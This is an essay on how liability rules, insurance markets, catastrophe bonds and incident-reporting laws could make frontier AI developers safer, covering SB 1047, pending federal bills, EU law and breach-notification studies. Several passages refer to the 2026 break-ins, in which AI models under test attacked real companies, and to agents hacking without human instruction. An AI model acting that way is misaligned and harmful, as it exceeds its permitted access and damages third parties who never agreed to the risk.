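Nuclear power is a precedent for combining liability with compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy insurance, but the law caps their liability, and the public bears the rest. Weil thinks a cap would be a mistake for AI. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so regulators can require safe operation. No such rules exist for frontier models, so Weil wants developers to keep a financial reason to prevent the largest losses. In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion catastrophe, a developer whose liability stopped at $12.5 billion would have no financial reason to spend anything to prevent it.

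A law also has to define which catastrophes count. The Institute for Law & AI suggests covering harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from attacks on critical infrastructure. Congress has already set a precedent by creating strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals.

These are mostly harms that a criminal would cause deliberately with a model's help. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model it had released openly. But if Chinese developers learned from the same model, OpenAI rushed to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model caused an accident, no court would make Meta pay for its part. Liability would therefore not cover some of the harm from racing. It would also do little to prevent theft by a foreign government if no company could stop it, and Weil thinks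 some direct regulation and government help with security may be necessary there.

Channelling can't help a victim who never discovers that an AI model was involved.

### A duty of care

California nearly adopted a different approach in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

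The bill would have given victims no new right to sue. The state's attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. That is small compared with the damage from a catastrophe, but the attorney general could also have acted against an imminent threat before anyone was hurt, whereas ordinary liability usually begins only after the harm.

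As under Varian's negligence rule, a court would have to decide how much care is enough, which is hard when common practice is poor. Several developers failed to isolate their test machines before the break-ins of 2026, so a court that judged each by what the others did might have excused them all. But a court can require more than common practice. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Such a ruling is easier when the missing precaution is cheap and obvious, as isolating the test machines was.

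Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by use, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI.

The states that have since passed frontier AI laws rely on transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, three of these laws cap a developer's total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million. Penalties of that size would hardly affect the safety budget of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though the bad publicity might. The duty of care has also returned in Congress, where Senate negotiators wanted to impose one on AI companies in a draft that would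 override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### The law in late 2026

Americans harmed by AI still depend mainly on state tort law, under which people sue for injuries and losses. At a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that these old rules are flexible enough to apply to AI, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

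A few courts have begun to adapt. In a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a court let a claim proceed that the company's chatbot was a defective product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling didn't establish that the company was at fault. The case also concerned harm to a user, and people harmed by a product they don't use may find it harder to sue.

Liability law has another gap when AI agents act on their own. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when no person told an agent to attack. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that if an agent did something that would be criminal for a person to do, current law might hold nobody responsible. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. The Trump administration argues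 that existing liability law works better than new rules, but gaps like this one weaken that argument.

Several bills would fill the gap, in different ways:

- **The Hawley-Murphy bill** would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that both developers and operators could face criminal as well as civil liability. A developer that had taken reasonable precautions would presumably escape.
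- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain.
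- **The RISE Act**, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would do the reverse. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as a conditional shield from lawsuits for developers that disclose how they trained and specified their models.

The SAFE AI Act's clause targets accidents that harm third parties, which the market gives developers the least reason to prevent. It seems to fit the break-ins of 2026 well, since nobody intended the models to attack real companies. It might not apply when a criminal uses a model to do harm, because the model would then be doing what its user intended. The clause also doesn't solve the problem of damages too large for a developer to pay. The draft act had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

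The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, and can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either too hard to prove. Companies can't use contracts to escape liability to victims.

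The directive also takes some of the old objections into account. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a business, and it lets a small software firm agree with the manufacturer it supplies that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from it. But only individuals can claim, so companies like those that AI models broke into during tests would have to rely on other laws. A developer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose faults often surprise their own developers.

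A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who still had to prove fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Future of Life Institute had already criticised the proposal as too weak and called for strict liability instead. It argued that people harmed by general-purpose AI would struggle to get the evidence they needed.

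Developers have been more willing to accept general responsibility for safety than legal liability. The White House Accord makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely, but it gives victims no right to compensation. OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted federal legislation that would materially raise safety standards, but it did not endorse a liability rule. In 2024, it had opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI.

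Anthropic asked California to weaken the bill's pre-harm enforcement and focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The original request reflected a reasonable fear that officials would choose the wrong precautions. But that approach would have relied most on liability in cases where a developer might be unable to pay.

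## Would insurers make developers safer?

Companies that face expensive lawsuits usually insure against them, so tougher liability for AI developers would leave insurers paying many of the claims. Insurers would then have a reason to prevent accidents, but developers would lose less when one happened.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, and Trout lists several ways it can prevent them. It can charge careless customers a higher premium, make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, and require particular precautions. It can also reject claims from customers who broke the terms of their policy.

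Insurers' strongest threat is to refuse cover altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, gives the example of the 2012 sanctions on Iran. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When Western governments cut off that insurance, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian oil.

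Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) notes that American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products, and in 1959 founded an institute that developed crash ratings for cars and lobbied for airbags. According to the paper, this work contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Better roads, medicine and government rules presumably contributed as well, so the insurers' share is hard to estimate.

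An insurer may gain from precautions that its customers would skip. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. The homeowner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain whenever one of them used another's safety research.

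### When cover makes a developer careless

Insurance can also create moral hazard. The invented accident would cost outsiders $50 billion and has a yearly risk of 2 percent, which the first $250 million of safety spending cuts in half. This time, the developer could pay only $12.5 billion. The table compares having no insurance to buying cover for the full $50 billion from an insurer whose premium includes nothing for its own costs or profit.

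| Arrangement | Yearly safety spending | Remaining yearly risk | Developer's total expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | nothing | 2% | $0.25 billion |
| Premium ignores precautions | nothing | 2% | $1 billion |
| Premium falls by half of the expected harm that precautions prevent | $0.10 billion | 1.4% | $0.96 billion |
| Premium falls by all of the expected harm that precautions prevent | $0.25 billion | 1% | $0.75 billion |

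A premium that ignores precautions doesn't make this developer more careful. But it quadruples the cost of running the model, so the developer won't release one that earns less than $1 billion a year.

The same premium would make a richer developer less careful. A company that could pay the full $50 billion would spend $250 million a year on precautions without insurance. Once it had bought cover at a fixed price, it would have no financial reason to spend anything on them. To make either developer more careful, the insurer has to see the developer's precautions and reward or require them.

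### What happened in cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their terms every year, much faster than a regulator could write rules. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to improve security.

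The market started with coverage for data breaches, after a 2002 California law made companies report them and victims began to sue. It later expanded to other attacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

Insurers judged customers mainly by long questionnaires, which asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity as well as a password). A company could answer yes even if it had left some old accounts unprotected. Proper inspections would have revealed more, but Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers feared losing customers to less demanding rivals. Most therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little.

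Insurers also learned less from attacks than the government had hoped. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court.

In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as a sign that insurers understood the risk poorly. Trout instead attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mostly to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on less secure systems. The pandemic can't explain the claims from 2019, but insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, have since returned to their earlier levels.

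Trout also points to 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses but the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4 percent. This suggests that insurers set premiums fairly well for the market as a whole. Trout acknowledges that it doesn't show they can tell a careful customer from a careless one.

Insurers have become stricter. Trout reports that they now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. They also scan customers' systems continuously, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes the same change. Companies that can show good oversight of their suppliers may get broader cover or a lower price.

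Currat and colleagues mention studies which found that cyber insurance can improve customers' security practices. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, collected these studies. Insurers also turn away some companies with poor security, which could make insured firms look better even if none of them had improved. The most useful study would follow similar firms with and without insurance and count successful attacks on each group.

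Cyber insurance has limited influence because it covers so little. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that it pays for only 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. The figure is rough, since estimates of total losses range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. Small and medium-sized firms are the least well insured, and even large firms may not have enough cover for a major attack.

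Many policies also exclude the largest risks, such as attacks by governments or on critical infrastructure. A flaw in Windows or a big cloud service could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and an insurer can't spread that risk by signing up customers in different industries. These exclusions can lead to long disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, insurers argued that a war exclusion freed them from paying the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. An appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the two sides settled in January 2024.

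### Why AI might repeat the record

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way, except for visible and common risks such as self-driving car crashes, where insurers could collect enough data to set sensible premiums. But if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim's insurer may never know. Models also change so fast that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

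Few insurers employ people who can judge the safety of an AI system, and brokers and customers will press insurers to keep inspections light. Even an expert inspector wouldn't know which safeguards to demand, because researchers haven't agreed on what works. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect AI insurers, like cyber insurers, to set premiums by the customer's size and industry, and to do more to help customers avoid lawsuits than to help them avoid accidents.

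They conclude that only ex ante regulation is likely to significantly change how companies audit, test and protect their AI systems. They would begin by requiring companies to report harm and carry out audits and tests.

A regulator would face many of the same difficulties, as Schwarcz and Wolff admit. If nobody knows which safeguards prevent a disaster, a government can't choose them any better than an insurer can. But unlike an insurer, it can require every company to report, and it doesn't lose business by asking difficult questions.

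### A narrow mandate

Trout argues that insurance could work for frontier AI if the government designed the market carefully. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, and so has an interest in the outcome, but finished the research before joining the company, which didn't fund it.

Trout agrees that an ordinary insurance market would do little about catastrophes. Even a law requiring many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of general cover could fail. Insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little independence from it.

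Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for harms such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and couldn't be a captive, meaning an insurer owned by the companies it insures.

No ordinary insurer is likely to offer this. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. They probably wouldn't offer cover much above $500 million.

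Trout sees an opportunity in that shortage, because it would force the industry to create a specialist insurer. The developers could form a *mutual*, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could make existing insurers set up a joint underwriting association, in which they share the risk. At a rate of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year. Trout expects a mutual to be cheaper, because it returns any surplus to its members.

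With only a few customers and billions of dollars at risk, a specialist insurer would have to study the danger before any claims came in. It could stress-test live AI systems much more cheaply than anyone can test a nuclear plant, but such tests are better at finding common faults than at measuring the chance of a rare disaster.

Weil and Mackenzie Arnold warn in a commentary for LawAI that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that never has to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it.

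### The nuclear precedent

Trout's main evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1940s and 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Partly for this reason, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which made insurance compulsory. Insurers then formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to cover harm to the public. The operators later set up a mutual insurer for some of their other risks.

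The pool sends engineers to inspect each nuclear plant and adds a surcharge to the premium if they find problems. Its ratings correlate with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator. This suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from less safe ones, even though serious accidents are too rare to be a basis for comparison.

Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, their premiums implied about one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one every 20,000 years. A 1992 study of past accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

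Part of the insurers' success may have come from caution, since premiums for a poorly understood risk usually include a margin for error. That caution would still be useful in a regulator.

It is harder to tell how much safety the insurers added. Trout notes that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90 percent, and gives insurers much of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees the same plants and can shut them down. The precedent therefore supports using insurance alongside a strong regulator, but provides little evidence of how insurers would do without one.

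Nuclear plants also change slowly, whereas a developer may release several models during a one-year policy. And the insurers limited their exposure. The American pool's maximum payout has barely grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

### Where the two sides disagree

Schwarcz and Wolff agree with Trout that insurers will struggle to judge individual developers, will exclude catastrophes if they can, and will need better data on incidents. Neither side wants to leave the matter to an unregulated market.

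Schwarcz and Wolff differ most from Trout over why cyber insurers did so little for security. They emphasise that the risk was hidden and kept changing, while Trout puts more weight on market structure. The single specialist insurer Trout proposes wouldn't have to fear that strict inspections would drive customers to a rival. But having no rivals wouldn't help it learn which safeguards prevent a catastrophe, so Trout's design deals with only part of the problem.

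The two sides also want different things from premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff want premiums to reward precautions, but doubt that they will. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on the size of a company's operations, discourages it from expanding too fast (see the second row of the table above). Insurers can also require precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. If the worst danger comes from companies racing each other, a premium that rises with deployment could help, but it would do less about risky experiments inside a laboratory unless the insurer could measure those too.

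An insurer would also count only the losses it had promised to cover. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion and the insurer had promised to pay $2 billion, a yearly risk of 2 percent would give it an expected loss of $40 million a year. Halving the risk would save it $20 million a year, so it wouldn't spend $250 million to do that. A joint underwriting association, as the only insurer, could make the developer pay for the precautions, but the members of a mutual would be voting to impose the cost on themselves.

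Trout thinks that above a certain level of damage, having more at stake hardly changes how careful people are. That may be right about human behaviour, but in the Gordon-Loeb calculation the size of the stake matters a great deal. Trout also points out that a monopoly insurer might sometimes oppose higher industry standards, which could make its other customers liable for falling short of them.

Schwarcz and Wolff fear another decade of waiting for insurers, noting that Congress didn't pass a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Trout accepts that private regulation could crowd out public regulation, but argues that the two can support each other. For example, insurers backed airbags before the government required them.

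### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, and many would probably cover some of the harm it causes. But CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of one set of requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could leave a business without cover.

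Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI won't necessarily do so. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI can't be insured are exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is likely to develop.

Policies that neither include nor exclude AI are also a danger to insurers, who may not have charged for the risk. According to a July 2026 report from AIUC, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. Similarly, about 85 percent of insured losses from the NotPetya cyberattack fell on property policies that didn't mention such attacks. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, later required every policy to state whether it covered cyberattacks.

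Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public descriptions rather than the contracts. They found that insurers are specializing in different risks. Munich Re, for example, concentrates on models whose performance declines, Armilla on false answers, and Coalition on deepfakes.

Some of the new products reward or require safety work. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system misses it. AIUC requires customers to meet a security and reliability standard, and outside testers check their compliance every quarter. But the specialist policies that CSIS describes pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer and mainly protect businesses against everyday failures.

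Frontier developers can buy more cover, but still very little compared with the losses from a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. Its standard contract also caps its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, so businesses that use its models bear much of the remaining risk.

CSIS makes four proposals:

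- a national database of AI incidents
- a working group of federal and state officials to agree on how broad exclusions should be
- a government backstop for catastrophic losses
- licensed auditors to check how businesses use AI

Fathom, the non-profit that developed the auditing idea, sponsored the paper. CSIS worries mainly that uninsured businesses will be slow to adopt AI. Slower adoption might reduce some risks, but a blanket exclusion gives a business no reason to choose a safer model, because it applies equally to careful and careless users.

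### Anthropic's warning to investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company also warned that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, and that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position.

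Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance didn't fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit.

Companies list even unlikely dangers in their prospectuses to keep shareholders from later complaining that they were misled, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. The point about insurers' capacity is easier to check, and it fits what insurers told Trout. It also means that Anthropic can't pass most of the cost of a catastrophe to an insurer. Insurance therefore creates little moral hazard for the largest risks at present, but insurers also have little reason to prevent them.

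### A mutual owned by the developers

In September 2026, Trout and two of AIUC's co-founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, proposed a mutual for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026). They argue that courts are too slow and too poorly equipped to manage AI risk. Most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for research.

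A mutual insurer would address several causes of underinvestment. Members would share the cost of research that helps them all. Each would also lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to object to a rival's carelessness. Trout writes in an earlier article that American law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, although a mutual couldn't arbitrarily shut out a competitor.

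The mutual's members would also be judging their own safety. No single developer would control the board, but all of them might prefer low premiums and lenient standards. They might be reluctant to share incident reports with one another, since a report could reveal what a new model can do. Trout's requirement for a strong credit rating would help keep premiums high enough, because a rating agency could downgrade a mutual that charged too little, but it would do less to keep safety standards high.

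### Government backstops

Governments have sometimes agreed to pay part of losses too large for private insurers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers faced $32.5 billion of losses and quickly restricted cover for terrorism or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stalled because banks often wouldn't lend without terrorism cover. In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which promised federal money for the largest losses.

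Developers and insurers may take less care if taxpayers bear the worst losses. CSIS therefore prefers the nuclear model, in which each operator's own insurance pays first, then all the operators contribute, and the government pays only after that. AIUC's July report suggests about $500 million of private cover for AI, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

These layers would keep some pressure on developers but would cover little of the loss from a catastrophe. If the industry fund held $30 billion, the fund and private insurance together would pay about 3 percent of a $1 trillion loss. The government could charge developers in advance for the rest of the risk, much like a tax on danger. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might one day help set the price, but says they need considerable work first.

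A backstop also needs a clear definition of what it covers. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, and a single agency oversees them, so officials can easily tell when one has had an accident. A faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries, and they might argue for years over whether the model was to blame. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop but wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect.

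### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also pay investors to take on some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that catastrophe bonds could cover what insurers won't and push developers to adopt tougher safety standards. Investors in such a bond put up money in return for a high rate of interest. They get their money back when the bond expires, unless a defined disaster happens first, in which case the money goes towards the losses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has already used catastrophe bonds for earthquakes.

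Because investors pay in advance, the money would still be available if the disaster bankrupted the developer. The public could also estimate the danger from the interest rate, which would rise if investors lost confidence in a developer's safety work.

The financial incentive would be modest unless the bonds were very large. On a $500 million bond with a 2 percent yearly risk, investors would need about $10 million a year to cover their expected losses. A developer that halved the risk would save about $5 million a year. Investors would also have to estimate that risk from the same tests and incident reports everyone else uses.

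## Did breach notification laws work, and would AI incident reporting?

Courts, insurers and bond investors can respond only to accidents they hear about, and companies often prefer to keep quiet. Since 2003, American states have passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is lost or stolen. Frontier AI developers now have similar duties, but there is much more evidence about the older laws.

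### Two ways disclosure can help

A company that has to announce its failures may take more care to avoid them. The announcement also lets victims protect themselves, for example by closing an account before a thief uses it. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti connects the first effect with the saying that sunlight is a disinfectant, and the second with people's right to know.

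The best-known American precedent for shaming is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Factories that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report how much they release, and the government publishes the figures. The inventory doesn't limit the pollution. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 1995 study by James Hamilton, which found that companies lost 0.3 percent of their stock market value, or about $4.1 million, on the day of the first disclosure. A 1997 study by Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell the most later cut their emissions the most. This is encouraging, although those companies may also have had the most pollution that was cheap to cut.

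Disclosure can also work through customers. When restaurants had to display their hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and fewer people got food poisoning. But customers can rarely check a company's data security and switch as easily as a diner can read the grade at the door and eat somewhere else.

California's legislature wanted both effects when it passed SB 1386 in 2002. The law, which took effect in July 2003, made companies tell Californians about a breach of their unencrypted personal data "without unreasonable delay". The duty depended on where the customer lived, so a shop in Oregon that lost a Californian's data had to notify them. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law, and by 2018 all 50 did.

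### What happened to identity theft

Counting breaches before and after a law reveals little about whether it worked, because the law forces companies to admit breaches they would once have hidden. Researchers have mostly counted identity theft instead, using victims' reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. States passed their laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

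That comparison would be unfair if states passed laws because theft was already rising. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more theft acted sooner. Joe Simitian, one of the California law's sponsors, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and an unrelated concern about digital signatures.

In a 2008 draft covering 2002 to 2006, Romanosky and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of breach notification laws on identity theft. Most of the 28 states that had a law by then had passed it within the previous two years. In a later draft with data up to 2009, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft by 5.7 percent, with a plausible range from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. The estimate in the published paper, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), was 6.1 percent.

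The estimate is somewhat fragile. In the later draft, the fall was only about 4 percent and marginally significant when the outcome was thefts per 100,000 people instead of the percentage change in thefts. Strict laws seemed to work no better than weak ones.

It's also unclear whether the 6.1 percent fall is in all identity theft or only in theft caused by breaches. The paper describes it as a fall in theft caused by breaches, but the FTC's figures include every kind, such as the use of a card from a stolen wallet. If breaches caused 35 percent of all identity theft, the highest share the paper mentions, a 6.1 percent fall in the total would require theft from breaches to fall by about 17 percent, which would be a large effect for laws whose warnings many people ignored.

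### Some provisions seem to matter more

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* extended the data to 2020 and examined individual provisions. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that hadn't, choosing the weights so that the mix had similar levels of theft before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap in theft that opened between the state and the mix afterwards.

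| Provision | Average change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell customers | −5.6% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for telling customers | −9.3% |
| Duty to report stolen encrypted data if the thief could decrypt it | −11.5% |
| Right for customers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

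The effect of the basic duty to notify customers varied so much between states that Kesari sees little evidence it made a difference. Requiring companies to tell a regulator seems more useful. Attorneys general know more about security than most customers do, and can investigate, demand refunds or join other states in a lawsuit. After a breach at Uber, the states together obtained a $148 million settlement. But Kesari's method can't establish that attorneys general's knowledge and powers are why the provision worked.

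The last row is surprising, because a company that has to report every breach can't hide a serious one by calling it harmless. Perhaps people who get too many warnings stop reading them. The extra warnings might also have increased reports of theft rather than theft itself, but Kesari doubts this.

These results only partly agree with earlier work. Kesari notes that Sullivan and Maniff, using data up to 2015, also found less identity theft where companies had to tell regulators and credit agencies. But they found more theft where laws had deadlines or covered encrypted data, and less where laws didn't exempt low-risk breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler found that the laws reduced neither breaches nor identity theft. The evidence for involving a regulator is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular deadline or exemption.

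### Do customers punish a breach?

The shaming argument depends on a company losing business when people learn of its failures. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, using the case of Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement shops. Criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the chain in 2014. They used debit card payments that one large bank processed for 302 shops over the 20 weeks around the breach announcement.

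The breach affected every Home Depot, so there were no unaffected shops to compare. Hydari and colleagues instead compared 188 shops within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. Angry customers could switch more easily at the shops near a Lowe's, so sales there should have fallen further. The researchers found no such difference.

By the usual statistical standard, the sales estimate can't rule out an extra fall of about 16 percent at the shops near a Lowe's. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise and rules out an extra fall of more than about 5 percent. The method would miss customers who left both groups of shops in equal numbers, but the results are still good evidence against a large local loss of customers.

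Home Depot's customers may have been unusually forgiving because banks refund most card fraud. A business whose AI agent leaked its own files would have more reason to leave the developer. But if an agent harms outsiders, the developer's customers may be as forgiving as Home Depot's were.

Companies can also lose money without losing customers. According to Romanosky and colleagues, the retailer that owns T.J. Maxx reported $178 million in costs from a breach it disclosed in 2007. A year later, its quarterly profit was up 47 percent.

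### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different outcomes, and a law could help people limit the damage from a breach without making breaches rarer. But even studies of identity theft reach different conclusions, for three main reasons.

Differences in when states passed their laws can bias a simple regression. Suppose one state passes a law in 2005 and another in 2008, and each law cuts theft by 2 percent a year from then on. The regression partly uses the first state as a benchmark for the second. In 2008, theft falls by 2 percent in both, so in that comparison the second law appears to have done nothing. Kesari's method avoids this by building the stand-ins from states without the provision, but few such states were left by the end.

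The FTC figures also depend on victims noticing the theft and reporting it. A breach letter might prompt someone to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored, which would make a useful law look harmful. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and their result held up.

Finally, thieves and companies both operate across state lines. If California's law made a national retailer improve its security, customers in Texas would be safer too, and a comparison of the two states would find no effect. The studies may therefore understate what the first laws achieved. This spillover could also explain why states that passed their laws late seem to have gained less.

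### Other effects, good and bad

The laws also produced information that made it possible to compare breaches across sectors, which nobody could have done while companies kept them secret. By 2007, volunteers had compiled a public list of 773 American breaches involving about 267 million records. Businesses and educational institutions had each suffered about a third of the breaches, but the average business breach exposed 850,000 records, compared with 24,000 for a school or university.

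Lawsuits and a market for cyber insurance followed the notices. Interviews with chief security officers in 2007 suggested that the prospect of a public notice helped them get money and attention from senior managers. These effects are hard to quantify, but they may have mattered more than the letters to customers.

The notification letters worked poorly. Few told people which data the company had lost or whom to call, and Massachusetts forbids companies from explaining in the letter how the breach happened. In one survey, 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored a breach letter. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of 163,000 people accepted free credit monitoring.

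A company also can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Thieves had been in Home Depot's systems for months, apparently without the company knowing, when the journalist Brian Krebs broke the news. Disclosure laws can make companies less likely to detect breaches. In the 2008 draft, Romanosky and colleagues warn that if admitting a breach is too costly, a company has less reason to install tools that would detect one. For the same reason, lawyers who oversee breach investigations sometimes discourage written findings, which leaves other companies with less to learn from.

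### AI reporting duties in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has a similar duty in its AI Act for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules:

| | California | New York | European Union |
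|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or basic rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
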